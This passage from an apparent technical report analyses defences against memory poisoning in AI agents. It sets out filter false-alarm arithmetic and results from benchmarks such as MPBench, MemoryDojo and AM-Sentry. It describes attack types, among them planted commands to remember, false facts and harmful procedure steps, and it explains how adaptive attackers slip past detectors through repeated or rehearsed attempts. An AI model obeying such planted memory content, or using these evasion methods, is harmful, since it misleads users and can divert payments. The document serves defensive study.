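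By that standard, two memory products and A-MemGuard, the defence that compares retrieved memories with each other, were no more robust than a plain 4-billion-parameter model with suitable prompts. Each did worse than the plain model in at least one category. Fine-tuning the model on examples built around a single conversation raised all three scores. However, the source of a message was a helpful clue in this test, because genuine changes came from people talking about themselves, while attacks came in text that the user had not written. That clue would not separate a supplier's real notice from a fraudulent one, since they would arrive through the same channel.

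### When most alarms are false

Consider again the filter that catches 9 of the 10 manipulative messages in every 1,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which makes 58 to 59 flagged messages in total. With $p$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha} = \frac{0.009}{0.009+0.0495} \approx 0.15.$$

If the agent deletes everything the filter flags, it loses about 50 sound messages to stop 9 manipulative ones. This is better than ignoring the filter only if storing a manipulative message does more than 5.5 times as much harm as losing a sound one.

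A person could check each flagged message instead. If each check costs $20, like the telephone call in the earlier example, 58.5 checks cost $1,170, or $130 for each manipulative message found. Reliable checks are cheaper than deletion if losing a sound message costs more than about $24. But a person who finds that five out of six alarms are false may start approving messages out of habit.

Quarantine postpones the check until the agent needs the message. If the agent needs one flagged message in five, the company pays for about 12 checks instead of 58.5, and the cost falls to $234. The agent has to wait for those checks, so a flagged message about an invoice due today should go to a person at once, while a flagged remark about next year's prices can stay in quarantine.

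The right choice also depends on the channel.

| Manipulative messages per 1,000 | False alarm rate | Manipulative messages flagged | Sound messages flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |

On Moltbook, where 10a Labs classified 12.88% of posts as manipulative, about 73% of this filter's alarms would be correct, so deleting flagged posts would be easier to justify. In a test set with equal numbers of attacks and sound messages, 95% would be correct. A developer who looked only at the test-set figure would badly underestimate the share of false alarms in a company's own supplier channel.

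The filter also misses one manipulative message in this example. That message enters memory along with about 940 trustworthy ones, so payments still need a separate check.

### What four defences did to ordinary conversations

In *The Price of Safety*, Pritom Bhowmik measured how much filtering harms an agent's performance when there are no attacks. The agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and stored its memories in mem0. It read five long conversations totalling 750 messages and answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran each defence three times and compared the results with the same agent's results without a defence.

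| Defence | What it does | Share flagged | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Searches each message for eight patterns typical of injected commands | 0% | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance check | Blocks messages that did not come from the user | 0% | +0.8 | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | A model judges each message before storage | 0.4% | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Reranker | A model judges each memory after retrieval | 2.2% | +0.6 | 3.0% |
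| All four together | | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, although the study could have missed a loss of a point or two. Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit, because blocking one message changes what the memory software extracts from later ones, which can raise or lower accuracy. Even with the provenance check, which never blocked anything, accuracy shifted by 9 points in one conversation.

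The reranker interfered more often than its effect on accuracy suggests. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions. A reviewer examined 50 of the dropped memories and found good grounds for dropping only two. Twenty-six of the other 48 were relevant to the question, but omitting them turned a right answer into a wrong one in only three cases. The reranker received each memory without the question or the original message, which probably made harmless fragments look odd. It also judged each memory again at every retrieval, so it dropped the same ones repeatedly.

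An earlier version of the study attributed a loss of 4.4 points to the reranker, but the agent with the reranker had used a different model to answer than the agent without it. Bhowmik later ran the reranker agent's model with no defence and found that the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points.

The defences' small effect on ordinary tasks may not carry over to a supplier channel. Two of them had nothing to act on in the conversations, and a filter that never fires causes no disruption whether or not it works. Other filters have been far more disruptive. *The Price of Safety* cites a test on the AgentDojo benchmark in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

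### Agents that remember more readily

How much a filter has to stop depends on how freely the agent saves and retrieves information. Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples. The attacks enter memory when an agent obeys a command to remember something, follows its own standing instruction to save useful information, condenses a conversation, or turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

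The tests covered OpenClaw and HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. The "used later" columns count only cases in which the agent had stored the false content.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect after an ordinary reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
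| Repetition that makes a claim seem important | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plain false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

HERMES stored false content about twice as often as OpenClaw on average, but the gap in actual harm is wider. Across the five attacks that apply to both agents, the product of the two rates averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for HERMES. For the bank message, which is a plain false fact, the products are 0.5% and 27%.

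Dash and colleagues conclude from this gap that agents are easier to exploit when they store and retrieve memories more readily. HERMES has a looser rule than OpenClaw about what to keep, condenses its memory more often and loads stored memories at the start of every session. They describe OpenClaw as retrieving memories only when the agent decides to search, but it also loads its file of lasting facts at the start of each session. The study covers only two agents and one model, so it can't establish how much each difference matters.

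The researchers then tried four tools designed to detect prompt injection.

| Tool | Attacks detected | False alarms | Explicit or patterned attacks detected | Attacks that resemble ordinary content detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

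PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model, did best. If 10 in 1,000 messages were manipulative, it would flag about 7 of them and 10 harmless ones, a much better ratio of correct flags to false alarms than in the worked example. If all 10 manipulative messages resembled ordinary content, it would miss about 6. DataFilter flagged a larger share of the harmless examples than of the attacks. Retraining or adapting three of the tools for memory poisoning helped only modestly. After these changes, PIGuard's detection rate rose to 47.7% and its false alarm rate to 5.3%, while PromptArmor caught slightly fewer attacks.

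### Effects over many sessions

The two agents in MPBench differ in more than their memory. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, gave the same agent five different memory systems. They joined office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions and planted one malicious instruction in a tool's output, usually in the first session. They then counted how often the agent carried it out in later sessions:

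$$\text{later tasks affected} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{t > t_j} z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j - t_j)}.$$

$T_j$ is the number of sessions in run $j$, $t_j$ is the session with the planted text, and $z_{j,t}$ is 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted in session $t$ and 0 otherwise. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna when all tasks in a run were of one kind. For the last two columns, another model first reworked the planted text for each memory system, practising on separate tasks.

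| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved planted content | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, adapted text | Runs affected at least once, adapted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

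Storage and retrieval don't fully explain these differences. Graphiti stored the planted text in nearly every run, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, and these often omit the instruction. Even when a task retrieved the original planted text, the agent acted on it at most about a quarter of the time.

A filter that removed only the first poisoned record would often have failed, because later records, such as the agent's note that it had followed the instruction, also contained the planted content. With the adapted text, 37% to 63% of the tasks that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one of these later records.

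Loading about 50 harmless conversations into memory first gave some protection. When the tasks were also of mixed kinds, the attack affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks, and the share was lower for every system than in the same mixed tasks without those conversations. A rate of 5.3% can still affect many users, and a single diverted payment may be enough for an attacker. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's instruction at least once in 45.2% of runs.

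The same test supports the link between good memory and exposure. A-MEM and Memora answered the most questions about the earlier conversations correctly (76.9% and 75.0%) and also had the highest shares of affected tasks. But five systems are too few to establish a rule, and Graphiti had a middling memory score and low exposure. Yang and colleagues tested no defences, so their figures measure exposure without a filter.

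### Security and usefulness together

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of filtering for an office assistant that reads email and calendar invitations. They tested five memory designs on four models. Without a defence, about 98% of the planted content entered memory and about 60% of the attacks changed the assistant's later behaviour.

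Their defence, AM-Sentry, has three policies for saving memories and an optional screen for retrieved ones, which gives six configurations. The lenient policy asks a model whether the information will be useful. The middle policy asks for scores from 0 to 1 for how identifiable the source is ($o$), how reliable the information is ($r$), what type of content it is ($t$) and how useful it will be ($u$). It admits the memory if

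$$0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad t(1-o) < 0.6.$$

The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. A false account number recorded as a fact therefore passes the second test whatever its source. If the model considers the number essential ($u = 1$), it also passes the first test, even with no reliability. The middle policy let most attacks through, and storage rates with Gemini 2.5 Flash were still 70% to 84%.

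The strict policy uses a seven-point checklist and rejects anything likely to redirect the agent's behaviour. A second model then looks for signs that someone has manipulated the first. On GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the average share of attacks stored to 15%. Adding the retrieval screen brought the success rate of the whole attack below 12%. The small model Llama 3.1 8B applied the checklist poorly and stored 77% of the attacks, but the retrieval screen reduced the final success rate of attacks to about 20%.

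Torres and colleagues measured usefulness with a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, including postponed deadlines and rescheduled meetings. With the A-Mem memory design, the stricter policies lowered the overlap between the assistant's answers and the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of correct tool calls hardly changed. Llama did worse because it also blocked legitimate memories, even under the lenient policy. ExpeL, which stores past action plans instead of facts, also became less useful as the policy grew stricter.

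For a capable model, that is a small drawback given that filtering stops most of these attacks. But an average over a week of email could barely change even if filtering removed one genuine notice about a bank account. The researchers chose the weights in their formulas by intuition, and none of the attackers in their tests knew about the defence.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attacker knows about a defence and can look for attacks it misses. Let $s_D(a)$ be the chance that attack $a$ succeeds against defence $D$. A fixed test measures the average of $s_D(a)$ over existing attacks, often written for other systems. An adaptive attacker searches for the attack with the largest $s_D(a)$, which can be close to 1 even when the average is close to 0.

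An attacker can get past a filter just by trying repeatedly. If the filter misses 10% of manipulative messages and each attempt is independent, an attacker who posts 22 different versions has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. The failed attempts also leave about 20 flagged messages, which could warn the company if the filter quarantines them instead of deleting them and someone looks.

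*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules. Earlier evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers used automated searches that learned from each failure and ran a contest with more than 500 people. Attack success rose above 90% for most of the defences.

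All four types of defence failed against adapted attacks. Two defences that added instructions or markings to the prompt let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adapted ones. A model trained to resist injections let through 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adapted ones. Three detectors let through more than 90% of adapted attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, which MPBench also tested, let through 71%. A method that relied on a hidden test prompt failed 76% of the time, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

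These attackers had generous resources. For instance, the search against detectors had access to the detector's score after each attempt. Someone posting in a supplier channel normally gets no such feedback, but could practise on a private copy of the detector if the company uses a widely available product. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Later tests of memory defences found a similar weakness. The untrained defence that had blocked every attack by rejecting nearly everything let through 12.5% to 37.5% of attacks once they targeted its components. Pulipaka and colleagues, whose optimised instructions failed on Kimi K2.6 under an adapted attack, also tested a plainer warning combined with markers around outside text. This worked on Kimi, which stored 3.0% of false memories about preferences and beliefs, but not on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which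 stored 56.4%. The original attack had reached 68.2% on DeepSeek, so the adapted version was clearly not the strongest possible, and a defence that survives it may still fail against a better one.

Attackers have fewer ways to exploit rules based on a message's origin. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes a memory divided into zones by source, in which a claim gains authority only with support from a zone that outsiders can't write to. An attacker who knew all the rules tried two strategies, 15 times each, and both failed every time because any supporting evidence the attacker could supply landed in the same untrusted zone. Fifteen trials alone are weak evidence, since an attack that works 18% of the time has a 5% chance of failing in all of them. The reason the attacks failed is more convincing, provided the software labels every source correctly and no trusted source is compromised.

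### Success rates that cannot be compared

Published rates often have the same name but measure different things.

| Study | What counts as success | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues, storage | The false content is in memory | All attacks |
| Dash and colleagues, later use | The false content affects a later answer or action | Attacks that reached memory |
| Yang and colleagues | The agent does what the attacker wanted | All later tasks |
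| Torres and colleagues, with the full defence | The content passes both checks and changes behaviour | All attacks |
| Nasr and colleagues | The model does what the attacker wanted during the test | Attacks in each defence's own test |

The 65% average for later use in HERMES is not directly comparable with the 60% for undefended office assistants, because the HERMES figure counts only attacks that reached memory. Multiplying a storage rate from one study by a later-use rate from another would not give a meaningful estimate of risk either, because the attacks, models and memory systems differ.

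The same tool can get very different results in different tests. DataFilter detected 23% of the attacks in MPBench and none of those written by Torres and colleagues. PromptArmor caught 42.5% of the MPBench attacks that resembled ordinary content. In the office test, where it ran on a different model, it caught 85% of the emails with direct commands but only 6% of the politely worded ones.

Test results also depend on the attacker's access. *MemForm* (2026) averages the results of five kinds of memory attack, which individually succeeded 62% to 81% of the time against GLM-5.2, but warns against treating the average as a single estimate of risk because the attacks assume different access. Sunil and colleagues similarly point out that an earlier attack, which entered memory over 95% of the time, was tested in largely idealised conditions.

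Results are safest to compare when they come from the same study and use the same model, attacks and starting memory. The two versions of *The Price of Safety* show how easily a difference between models can be mistaken for a drawback of the defence.

A company also can't take the share of manipulative messages, $p$, from any of these benchmarks, because the number of attacks in each one is a design choice. It has to estimate $p$ by checking a random sample of messages from its own channels, including those the filter let through. At the rate in the worked example, a sample of 300 would contain about three manipulative messages, too few for a precise estimate.
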